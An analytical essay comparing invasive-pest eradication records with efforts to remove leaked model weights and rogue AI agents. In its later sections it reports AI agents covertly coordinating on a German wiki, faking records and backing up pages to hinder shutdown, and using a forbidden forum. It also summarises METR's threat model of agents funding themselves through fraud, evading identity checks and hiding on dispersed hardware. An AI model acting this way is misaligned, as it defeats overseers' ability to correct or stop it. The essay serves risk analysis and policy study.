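A resident who finds an unfamiliar beetle can send the insect or a photograph of it to a government office. An entomologist identifies it, and if it is a listed pest, officials may have legal powers to enter land and destroy infested trees. A museum can keep the specimen so others can check the identification later.

The DseWiki moderator had no equivalent office to call. Helmut Leitner, who hosts that wiki and five others the agents used, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch. Axios reports that volunteers could read what agents had posted on most of the newly found sites but could not tell which company was running the agents.

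Public records of AI incidents are also much less reliable than good pest records. The OECD's incident monitor compiles its entries automatically from news articles, and two of them give different dates for the wiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. Anyone who used these dates to measure how long agents go unnoticed would be wrong by two or three years.

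Reports from developers would be more useful, since developers hold the logs. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but would not say when. No US law required such a report. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for these reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models.

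Under a voluntary system, an AI developer has the same reason to keep quiet as a farmer who might lose a crop. Australia's deed addresses this by compensating growers, but an AI company that reports an incident gets nothing in return and can expect bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Outside investigators can also feel pressure to soften what they report. METR's team, which had six days on OpenAI's premises and depended on the company for its data, acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. The team stood by its conclusions but said the worry had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

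## How often does eradication succeed once a species is established?

In the largest collections of past attempts, eradication succeeded about half the time against weeds and crop pests, in more than three-quarters of insect programmes with a known outcome, and in almost nine out of ten finished attempts to clear islands of rats, goats and other vertebrates. Most of these populations were small or isolated. Eradication has nearly always failed against species that had spread across much of a continent.

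Those failures gave eradication a bad reputation. In the mid-1990s, Bomford and O'Brien wrote in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent, despite many large attempts. They quoted the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who had called most such attempts "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting", meaning that hunters killed about as many animals each year as were born.

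### What the records show

Four studies have each compiled many eradication attempts. A chapter by Rejmánek and Pitcairn in *Turning the Tide* (2002) covers 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) covers 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to clear vertebrates from 998 islands.

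| Collection | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejmánek and Pitcairn, weeds | 53 | 24 | 45% | The other 29 were unfinished |
| Pluess and colleagues, crop pests, weeds and plant diseases | 136 | 66 | 49% | Unfinished campaigns count as failures |
| Tobin and colleagues, insects and relatives | 672 | 395 | 78% | Rate leaves out 167 unfinished or unknown |
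| Spatz and colleagues, island vertebrates | 1,550 | 1,081 | 88% | Rate leaves out unfinished attempts and 167 reinvasions |

The rates are not directly comparable because the researchers treated unfinished work differently. If the 167 unresolved insect programmes were counted as failures, the insect success rate would drop from 78% to 59%.

The success rate for islands leaves out 167 operations that removed a species that later came back. If the goal is an island that stays clear, these count as failures, and the rate drops from 88% to 78%. Rats account for 135 of the 167. They returned after about one in five of the operations that had removed every rat.

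### Why some attempts do better

The size of the infested area matters in all the studies that tested it. The Californian figures show this most plainly.

| Infested area, hectares | Eradicated | Unfinished | Share eradicated | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
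| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 42,751 |

At Rejmánek and Pitcairn's estimate of $96 per work hour, eradicating one of the smallest infestations cost about $6,000. Each of the four largest had already cost about $4.1 million and still had weeds. The three successes above 100 hectares are less impressive than their size suggests, because crews had to treat less than one hectare in each case and spent the rest of the work searching.

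Pluess and colleagues tested four possible explanations for success and found that only the extent of the infestation clearly mattered. Campaigns against a single infested site, such as one greenhouse, had the highest success rate, compared with 32% for national campaigns.

Area matters less for insects. Tobin and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by about 1.3. If a programme covering one square kilometre had a 90% chance of success, a similar one covering 10,000 square kilometres would have about a 76% chance. The larger programme would cost far more, though, because each tenfold increase in area multiplied the cost by about 2.6.

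Ease of detection made a bigger difference. The odds of success were about eight times as high for insects that are easy to detect, usually because there is a scent-baited trap for them. Programmes against moths and flies succeeded about 87% of the time, but those against beetles only 59%. Many beetles spend most of their lives inside wood, and crews often have to fell the tree to kill them.

Isolation seems to help eradication succeed, but being on an island is an imperfect measure of isolation. Vertebrate eradications on islands have a very high success rate, yet Pluess and colleagues found no advantage for islands. They counted the whole of New Zealand as an island, although a farm there can be less isolated than a greenhouse in the middle of a continent. Their larger study, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), found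 that campaigns did better in artificial habitats than in natural ones, and best of all in greenhouses.

Isolation is also not enough without a good method. Only four of 30 weed eradication projects in the Galápagos Islands succeeded. Rats are easier to eradicate because they leave no dormant seeds in the soil and aircraft can spread poison bait over an entire island. By 2002 New Zealand was clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first ones cleared about 40 years earlier.

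The evidence on whether a fast response helps is mixed too. Pluess and colleagues found no effect of reaction time in the 136 campaigns they studied, but authorities had started within a year in 74% of them, so there were few slow responses to compare. The larger study found that starting within four years of noticing the problem improved the chances of eradication. Speed probably helps mainly by keeping the infested area small.

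### How reporting affects the rates

Agencies have little reason to publicise a failed programme, and Tobin et al. and Spatz et al. both acknowledge that failures are probably missing from their records. Even if only half of the failures reached the databases, most eradication attempts would still have succeeded, with true success rates of about 64% for insects and 79% for island vertebrates.

Some biologists suspect that spectacular failures get more public attention than small successes, which may explain why eradication's reputation is worse than its record. The databases cannot correct for the fact that managers mostly attempt eradication where they think it will work, so we can infer little from the success rates about populations that nobody tried to remove.

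Some recorded successes may also be false. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, report that programmes often declare success after two years without a detection for animals, or three to five years for weeds. Whether this is long enough depends on how good the surveys are. If a yearly survey has an 80% chance of finding a surviving population, the chance of missing it two years in a row is 4%, but this rises to 25% if the survey has only a 50% chance of finding it.

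California had declared the oriental fruit fly eradicated 15 times by 1986, according to a count that Bomford and O'Brien cite. *The failure of success* found that the flies tended to return to the same places at ever shorter intervals. It concluded that the official test for eradication was too easy to pass and that flies had survived. New flies also arrive with imported fruit and are hard to tell from survivors. The oriental fruit fly accounts for 40 of the 672 insect programmes, so false declarations of eradication could noticeably inflate the success rate.

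### Six conditions

In 1995 Bomford and O'Brien published six conditions for eradicating a vertebrate pest, which many managers have since adopted:

1. Managers remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however many or few are left.
2. No new animals arrive.
3. The methods can reach every animal that is able to breed.
4. Managers can detect the animals when very few remain.
5. Eradication is a better bargain than continuing control, after discounting future costs and benefits.
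6. The law, landowners and the public allow the work to be finished.

Eradication cannot succeed unless all of the first three conditions are met. The other three determine whether it is a better choice than keeping numbers down. Bomford and O'Brien used this test to rule out eradicating feral goats from mainland Australia, partly because escaped farm goats would keep replacing them.

The fifth condition is stricter than it sounds, because the costs come early and the benefits late. Bomford and O'Brien describe a campaign that costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and then prevents $8 of damage per hectare a year forever. If the benefits start only when the pest is gone, then at an interest rate of 3% they are worth about $198 per hectare today, against costs of $136. At 10% the benefits are worth only $31 and the costs $98, so the campaign loses money even if it eradicates the pest.

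Public opposition can stop a technically sound campaign. When the US Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, the group Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy had to use only non-lethal methods, which did not work.

### Removing faster than they breed

The first condition can be put as a formula. Suppose a population multiplies by λ (lambda) in each period, and managers then remove a share r of it. The population at the end of the period is λ(1 − r) times what it was at the start, so it shrinks only if

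r > 1 − 1/λ

If a pest population triples each year, managers have to remove more than 67% of it annually to make it decline. Bomford and O'Brien report that feral pigs subject to control can increase by 86% a year and feral goats by 75%, so managers would have to remove at least 46% of the pigs or 43% of the goats each year. For feral horses, which increase by about 20% a year, removing 17% is enough.

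Eradication is too slow to be much use if the removal rate is only slightly above the threshold. The table shows how long it takes to reduce 10,000 animals to fewer than one if the population triples each period.

| Share removed each period | Change per period | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Grows by 20% | Never |
| 70% | Shrinks by 10% | 88 |
| 80% | Shrinks by 40% | 19 |
| 90% | Shrinks by 70% | 8 |
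| 99% | Shrinks by 97% | 3 |

A campaign that removes 70% of the animals each year takes almost a lifetime to eradicate them, and few governments would fund it for that long. Removing 90% a year shortens this to eight years, but only if the campaign can sustain that rate when hardly any animals are left.

### Why the last few cost most

As a population shrinks, hunters usually can't keep removing animals at the same rate, because each remaining animal takes longer to find. Suppose the cost of finding an animal doubles whenever the population halves. Ignoring births, removing nine animals from a population of 10 then costs about as much as removing 9,000 from a population of 10,000.

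Eradicating feral goats from Raoul Island, a New Zealand island of about 2,900 hectares, took 12 years. Hunters spent 1,000 days finding the last goat, and the last five goats cost $10,000 each. During the campaign, the surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the vegetation grew back, giving them more cover and food. Their birth rate doubled, so hunters had to remove twice the share they had before. A quicker campaign would have given the goats less time to adapt.

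Managers can sometimes find the last survivors by switching methods. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, they removed possums by trapping and poisoning, then used trained dogs to find those that remained. Goats seek company, so hunters fit one with a radio collar and follow it to the others. This doesn't work for feral pigs, which are less sociable. A strong Allee effect, like that of the spongy moth, can also eliminate the survivors, but for most pests nobody knows how small a population has to be before it dies out.

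Many weeds leave a seed bank, a store of living seeds in the soil that can sprout years later, so killing every visible plant removes only part of the population. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* lists long-lived seeds and a large infested area among the most commonly cited obstacles to eradicating weeds. *Helenium amarum*, a North American weed, occupied little more than 50 hectares in Queensland, yet eradicating it took 39 years.

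Suppose the soil holds 10,000 seeds and 30% of those remaining sprout or die each year. If crews kill every seedling before it makes seeds, fewer than one seed is left after 26 years. If they miss a single plant in the last year and it drops 1,000 seeds, they need another 20 years. Crews therefore have to keep returning to places where they have seen nothing for years.

### Hornets, mussels and flies

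The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that attacks honeybee colonies, turned up in Washington State in late 2019. State entomologists caught hornets, attached radio transmitters to them and followed them to their nests. They destroyed one nest in 2020 and three in 2021, all in the same county. The first nest contained more than 70 queens, which could have founded new nests the following spring. The state and federal governments declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024, after three years without a confirmed sighting.

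The hornet met the conditions unusually well. There were few nests, and searchers could find a whole colony by following one tagged worker back to its nest. The public also wanted the hornets gone and helped look for them.

By late 2026, Idaho's copper treatments had greatly reduced the quagga mussel population in the Snake River but had not eradicated it. The first treatment also killed several tons of fish.

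If there were 100,000 adult mussels (an invented number) and they declined by 77% a year, as the larvae did in 2026, the state would need about eight years to reduce them to fewer than one. It could take less time if the last mussels are too scattered to breed, or much longer if some live in places the copper doesn't reach.

Copper has worked against mussels elsewhere. In 1999 Australian authorities found a Caribbean relative, the black-striped mussel, in a 12.5-hectare marina in Darwin, probably within six months of its arrival. They closed the marina, treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and eradicated the mussel. The Snake River is harder to treat because its current dilutes the copper and carries larvae downstream.

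The larvae of the New World screwworm, a fly, eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife and occasionally people. American scientists found that they could eradicate the fly by breeding it in factories, sterilising the flies with radiation and releasing them in huge numbers. A female normally mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, her eggs don't hatch. The method becomes more effective as the wild flies become rarer.

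Suppose a wild population has a million males and would triple each generation if left alone, and aircraft release nine million sterile males per generation. In the first generation, 90% of matings fail and the number of wild males falls to 300,000. Sterile males then outnumber wild males by 30 to one in the second generation and by about 300 to one in the third. The wild population disappears in four generations, whereas a method that removed 90% each generation would take 12.

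The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966, although flies from Mexico caused outbreaks until 1982. The campaign then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America and had cleared it from Panama by 2006. The fly still lives in South America, so a factory in Panama has had to keep producing sterile flies for a barrier near the Colombian border.

The barrier failed in the early 2020s. Cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024, and by September 2025 there was a case less than 70 miles from Texas. The United States stopped imports of live Mexican cattle and announced a factory in Texas that would produce up to 300 million sterile flies a week, about three times the output of Panama's factory. The original campaign succeeded only as long as the barrier held, because the second condition (that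 no new animals arrive) was never permanently met.

### What managers do after giving up

Managers who can't eradicate a species usually try to contain it, reduce its numbers, or protect the places that matter most. Each can be worthwhile, but the work has no end date. Bomford and O'Brien count even an eradication campaign as continuing control if it has no deadline.

Containment can achieve a great deal without eradicating the species. Witchweed, a parasitic plant that attacks maize, once infested 20,000 square kilometres of North and South Carolina. After 45 years and more than $250 million, an eradication campaign had not eliminated the weed, but it had reduced the infestation to about 28 lightly infested square kilometres and kept the weed from spreading to farms in other states.

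For weeds that already cover more than about 10,000 hectares, Rejmánek and Pitcairn think the only effective long-term method may be biological control, which means releasing an insect or disease that attacks the weed. Biological control reduces a weed's numbers over a large area but seldom eliminates it, and the insect or disease may also attack other plants.

Protecting a valued site can cost much less than clearing a region, but the expense recurs. In Yathong Nature Reserve, in New South Wales, rangers poisoned foxes across 20,400 hectares to save the malleefowl, an endangered ground-nesting bird. The first round of baiting cost 18,000 Australian dollars. Baiting the reserve and neighbouring farms to keep new foxes out cost about 16,000 dollars a year, and some foxes still got in. The yearly expense may still be worthwhile if the birds survive.

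The New Zealand Department of Conservation describes a goal called zero density for weeds that keep reinvading a site. Staff remove every plant they can find and keep returning to remove new ones, without expecting reinvasion to stop.

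## Could leaked weights or a population of AI agents be removed?

Authorities could probably remove a small population of AI agents if they could find the machines it was running on. They almost certainly could not remove the weights of a model that thousands of people had downloaded. Anyone who kept the weights could restart the agents, so the removal might not be permanent.

### The six conditions applied to AI

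Bomford and O'Brien wrote their six conditions for eradicating goats, pigs and other vertebrate pests. The table applies them to published or widely leaked weight files and to running agents that carry their own weights.

| Condition | Weight files | Running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces replacement | No. Copying is quick and costs almost nothing | Possible while the agents are few |
| No new arrivals | No. Anyone with a copy can share it again | Only if nobody can restart the agents from stored weights |
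| Methods reach every copy that can multiply | No. Disconnected drives are out of reach | Partly. Hosting companies can close rented servers, but stolen machines may be abroad or in people's homes |
| Managers can detect the last few | No. An idle file gives no sign | Partly. Power use, network traffic and payments leave traces |
| Eradication is a better bargain than continuing control | Rarely, because the search would never end | Often, for a small outbreak |
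| The law, owners and the public allow it | Doubtful. Investigators would have to search private drives | Courts have allowed it for ordinary malicious software |

A published weight file meets none of the first three conditions, which are the essential ones. Weights are even harder to clear than a weed's seed bank, because seeds in the soil gradually die, while the owner of a file can move it to a new drive before the old one fails.

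Suppose investigators had a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, which is very generous. They would have a 90% chance of removing all of ten copies, a 37% chance of removing all of a hundred, and about a 0.004% chance of removing all of a thousand. Recovering stolen weights is therefore realistic only while very few people have them.

Running agents are easier to remove than leaked weights because they need hardware, electricity and usually money, but they can multiply quickly. If their number doubles every hour, a continuous clean-up has to remove more than half of them each hour to shrink the population. A clean-up that happens once a day would have to remove all but about one in 17 million. Acting on every machine at the same moment would work much better.

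Removing every running agent would still leave the weights on somebody's drive. If the agents used a published model, their population could return at any time, as rats can return to an island where ships still land. Removal would still be worthwhile, because whoever restarted the agents would have to begin with only a few.

### Recalling a leaked model

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that the model was soon available through several torrents. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central site to shut down.

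On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that had many copies on the site. Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed as much as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories (project folders).

GitHub acted thoroughly on the takedown request, but this made the model only slightly harder to find, and only on GitHub. In June two US senators wrote to Meta, complaining that the full model had appeared online within days and was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Senator Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so people had little reason to look for the leaked version.

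Mistral did not try to recall the model that a customer's employee leaked in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the leaked file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. On the Hugging Face page that hosted it, he only suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution". A watermark can help a company identify who leaked a file, but it does not help recover the copies.

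A developer can withdraw a hosted model much more easily than it can remove leaked weights, because customers never have the hosted model's weights. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 this way in June 2026.

Barnett rates how easily governments could undo various losses of control over AI. The spread of untracked AI chips is "difficult" to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible". Barnett also gives the "almost impossible" rating to releasing a model that can sustain itself without people, and to training a catastrophically dangerous model, even if nobody releases it.

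The last rating reflects Barnett's view that a developer could not prove to rival governments that it had deleted every copy. Even tamper-proof training records would not be enough, because someone with access to the hardware might reconstruct the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

If a dangerous model already exists, Barnett would have governments monitor the machines that could run it. For example, new AI chips could be built to work only if their location is verified. Governments could then look for running copies of the model, which are easier to find than a stored file. The monitoring would still miss small models, and somebody may have copied the weights before it began.

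### What worked against worms and botnets

The closest precedents come from computer security, where people have tried to remove software that spreads. Many of these attempts targeted botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals or spies control.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw it used a month before the worm appeared. Each infected machine looked for instructions at internet addresses that the worm calculated each day, 250 of them in early versions. Security companies and internet registries formed a working group that calculated the same addresses and registered them first. When a later version generated 50,000 addresses a day, the group arranged to block them across the domains of more than a hundred countries.

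This cut the worm off from its makers, who later abandoned it, but the machines stayed infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million were still infected six years later. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect. The infection seemed to be disappearing even more slowly than machines running Windows XP, an outdated version of Windows. Some internet companies may have decided that a worm its makers no longer controlled was not worth removing.

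Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later used it to install other criminals' software. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized control of its servers. German police then used the botnet's own update system to send infected machines a version that uninstalled itself on 25 April. Emotet came back that November. Its code and some of the people behind it remained, and it reached new victims through another botnet, TrickBot, which Microsoft and the US military had tried to shut down a year earlier.

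Emotet returned because the second condition was not met. The police had cleared the infected machines but had not removed everyone who could restart the botnet.

In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a court-authorised clean-up of a version of the spying program PlugX, which it attributed to hackers working for the Chinese government. This version had been spreading by itself on USB sticks, and its operators had stopped using the internet address from which they controlled it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for seven dollars and found tens of thousands of infected machines contacting it every day.

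The PlugX malware happened to contain a command for deleting itself. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send it, and the FBI tested it to check that it did not damage anything else on a computer. With nine warrants from US judges, the FBI then removed the malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The command could not reach infected USB sticks that were unplugged, and these could infect a computer again. A stored weight file presents the same problem, except that somebody has to start the model deliberately.

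These successes depended on defenders taking over the channel the operators used to control the infected machines. Text-file agents have a similar weak point because they rely on hosted models, but the companies that provide those models would have to cooperate to block the agents. An agent that carries its own weights may have no such channel. Defenders would then have to break into each machine or persuade its owner to clean it, and owners were slow to clean machines infected with Conficker.

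Patching software flaws also helps, but less against a worm like Guan and colleagues' than against Conficker, which relied on one main flaw and a few other techniques.

### Could a population of agents resist being shut down?

In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control.

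METR considered the steps such a population would have to take. The agents would first need weights, which somebody might steal or publish, and then money. METR looked at business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and asks for a payment. If agents captured 5% of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could use shell companies to get past the identity checks of chip sellers and cloud firms, or buy gaming chips in shops. Finally, they could spread themselves over many small, hidden groups of computers. Experts METR consulted thought agents that used existing anonymity tools competently could probably hide most of these groups.

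$100 million would support a sizeable population of AI agents. The data-centre chip that ran Palisade's best small model rents for one or two dollars an hour, so that sum would pay for about 5,700 to 11,400 such chips for a year.

The hiding step matters most for removal. Suppose the population consists of 100 separate cells and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one. If finding one cell doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance of finding all 100 is only 0.6%, and any cells that survive can rebuild the population. But if all the cells use the same flawed method of hiding, investigators who discover the flaw may find every cell at once.

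The incidents of 2026 suggest that copies of the same model make similar mistakes. OpenAI's agents chose such recognisable names and phrases on the German wiki that a volunteer could find other sites by searching for them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face all depended on one internal software store. But neither group was trying to evade removal, and a population with more varied models and methods would be harder to find.

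Several of METR's steps look easier now than they did in 2024. GLM-5.3, a capable hacking model, is free to download, so nobody has to steal its weights. Agents have completed a chain of copies in a test, and Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes showed that a model can run without expensive chips. OpenAI's agents have hindered people who tried to stop them by backing up their wiki pages and faking some of their records.

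The argument about money and hardware has less support. The models in RepliBench struggled with identity checks, nobody has shown an agent paying for itself over a long period, and cheap household devices are very slow. Chips also age, so if governments and manufacturers kept agents from getting newer ones, the agents would be left with older hardware while their opponents' computers improved.

METR's argument that removal would not be easy still seems sound for a large population that has had time to spread out and hide. It applies less to the first few copies, which would have little money and few hiding places.

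### Pulses, shutdowns and the internet

If agents had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider extreme measures. Vermeer (2025) assessed some of these for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose options that would have worldwide effects and that the United States could in theory use at short notice without other countries' agreement.

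One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can burn out electronics below. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long. Each explosion would produce more than three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 warheads.

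The amount of damage the pulse would do is also very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing centres may be particularly well shielded. An unplugged drive holding model weights might well survive, because it has no long cables to pick up the pulse. The pulse would probably do serious damage to the power grid that people need. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

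Another option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and their automatic systems might undo the change.
- The organisations that run the internet's central directory could switch it off. The directory turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of its 12 operators are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries, so this is the more practical approach. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an agent could store the numerical addresses and carry on.
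- Governments could disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and about 600 undersea cables, built or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

An internet shutdown would at best contain the agents. People would still have to remove them, and organise that work without the internet. The police who cleaned up Emotet and PlugX sent their deletion commands over the internet, so a shutdown would also rule out the method that has worked best.

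Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on preventing this and planning for it together. His assessment deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, though he expects them to be important in any real response. His pessimism therefore does not apply to a small outbreak in a few known places.

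Even choosing between local and extreme measures would require knowing what had happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, that tested this. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One need that emerged was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

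### Fighting one spreading program with another

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though they are still speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread to infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them.

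Vermeer compares digital vermin to an invasive pest introduced on purpose. Biologists have long introduced species deliberately for biological control, with very mixed results.

The best-known failure of biological control is the cane toad. In 1935, scientists brought about a hundred toads to Australia, bred them and released their young to control beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads ate the beetles readily in captivity, but in the fields the adult beetles stayed near the tops of the canes, and the toads could not climb. Sourbut's essay on Australia's introduced species compares this to an AI system that passes a test and then fails in real use. The toads ate many other things, multiplied and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. They have spread across much of northern and eastern Australia, and every attempt to push them back has failed.

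Australia succeeded in controlling the prickly pear, an American cactus that had overrun about 24 million hectares of the country's east by the 1920s. Scientists found a moth in Argentina whose caterpillars eat the cactus, tested the caterpillars on other plants, and released the moth in 1926. Within about seven years, it had destroyed most of the cactus. Sourbut notes that the moth has not started eating much of Australia's native plant life.

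The moth succeeded because it had a narrow diet and depended on the cactus, so its numbers fell when the cactus became scarce. Some cactus survived, and the moth has had to remain in Australia to control it. A narrow diet also doesn't make the moth safe everywhere. Governments later released it in the Caribbean, and in 1989 it reached Florida, where it attacks native prickly pears.

Digital vermin would be more like the toad, because they would consume any computing power they could find, including that of hospitals, businesses and households. Vermeer would ideally include a switch for turning the vermin off after the crisis, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

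A hunter/killer AI could be more like the moth if it could reliably recognise its target. It might also have more computing power than the rogue AI, since a government could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But Vermeer thinks it might need as much independence as its target to win, and then people might lose control of it as well. Tight limits could keep it safe but make it too weak to be useful.

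In August 2003 an unknown programmer tried a simple version of this by releasing Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and searched for more machines to infect. The searches produced so much traffic that they disrupted networks, including one that the US State Department used to check visa applicants. Welchia did have a reliable limit, because its programmer had set it to delete itself in 2004.

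Police sent clean-up tools to machines infected with Emotet and PlugX, but only to those that had already contacted a server the defenders controlled. The tools did not spread by themselves. Defenders who can reach infected machines this way don't need digital vermin. The case for vermin is strongest when defenders have no such channel and the threat is already severe, but by then there would be little time to test the vermin.

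### Living with independent agents

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, expects that people will never be able to remove some agents, and asks how we should live with them. He calls an agent "self-sovereign" if no person can switch it off and it pays its own bills. The term comes from a 2026 paper by Dawn Song and co-authors. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes agents that could earn money online, for example by designing posters, and spend it on running more copies of themselves on cloud servers.

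Ball does not think all such agents would be harmful. Some might do useful work cheaply, because they would need only enough income to keep running. Others would turn to crime, which can pay better. His example is agents that search large collections of data for embarrassing secrets to use for blackmail. He says he cannot predict how many of each kind there would be, because that depends on the laws and incentives they face.

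His main argument against a complete ban is that if every independent agent were illegal, none could earn money legally, and they would have to turn to crime to keep running. He compares this with the American war on drugs, which made some of the harm from drugs worse.

The comparison assumes that agents respond to incentives somewhat as people do. An agent that pursues a long-term goal might do so, because it needs money and computers to reach the goal. But if an agent can steal computing power more easily than it can earn the money to rent it, it has little reason to obey the law. A ban could also discourage companies from openly creating independent agents, so it might reduce the number of agents even if it made the remaining ones more likely to commit crimes. Nobody has evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

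Ball proposes an identity system instead of a ban. Every agent would have a permanent number, similar to an American Social Security number. If an agent works for a person, everyone it deals with could see that it has an owner who is responsible for it. An agent with no owner would also have a number, and if it committed crimes, banks and other businesses could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets. People would need identifiers too, but Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, so they could prove they were human without revealing their names.

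Ball would bar unowned agents from some activities, such as buying property and operating heavy machinery, or at least make these difficult for them. He also considers attaching the identity to a model instead of a single agent. Enough crimes by copies of one model could then lead to a worldwide block on all its unowned copies. This would stop a blocked agent from making a copy with a clean record, but it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong. It would also be hard to enforce with open-weight models, which anybody can alter until they are difficult to recognise.

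The system would avoid one weakness of the tags in Stone and Stone's proposal for abandoned machines. An agent could still remove its number, but businesses could then refuse to deal with it. Agents could get around this by using a stolen human identity. The system also wouldn't remove agents that run on hacked TV boxes and never buy anything. It would mostly reduce the money and computing power available to agents, so it is closer to containment than to eradication.

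Parts of such a system are under discussion. In June 2026, Estonia announced a plan to give AI agents official digital identities. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan would extend the country's existing identity system to agents that act for users, without making them legal persons, although some newspapers took it to mean legal rights for machines. The plan would therefore help with agents that have an owner, but not with the unowned ones that worry Ball most. Agent identity also came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that this community has worked for decades on most of the problems involved, such as delegation and privacy.

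*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the identity systems now being built for the web can establish who an agent is, but not what it should be allowed to do. A new agent with a valid ID number and no history could still be about to commit a crime.

Ball admits that nobody is close to building what he describes, and he thinks a real loss of control is possible if nobody does. He doubts that the US government could lead the work, because Americans distrust federal identity schemes.

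The angriest objection to the essay is to its claim that independent agents are inevitable. One reader called it outrageous that people at the companies building uncontrollable systems keep saying so, as if they could stop only when somebody else made them. Ball had joined OpenAI that July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that his job would include shaping the company's internal governance and its policy on its most advanced models, which makes him one of the people who could make escapes less likely.

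Ball's employer doesn't make his prediction wrong. Capable open-weight models already exist, and some people say they intend to release independent agents on purpose, so somebody probably will eventually. But Ball also says that probably nobody could ever have prevented this, which is a much stronger and less convincing claim. Developers chose to publish those models, and OpenAI's staff chose to let a test continue after finding its agents using a forbidden message board.

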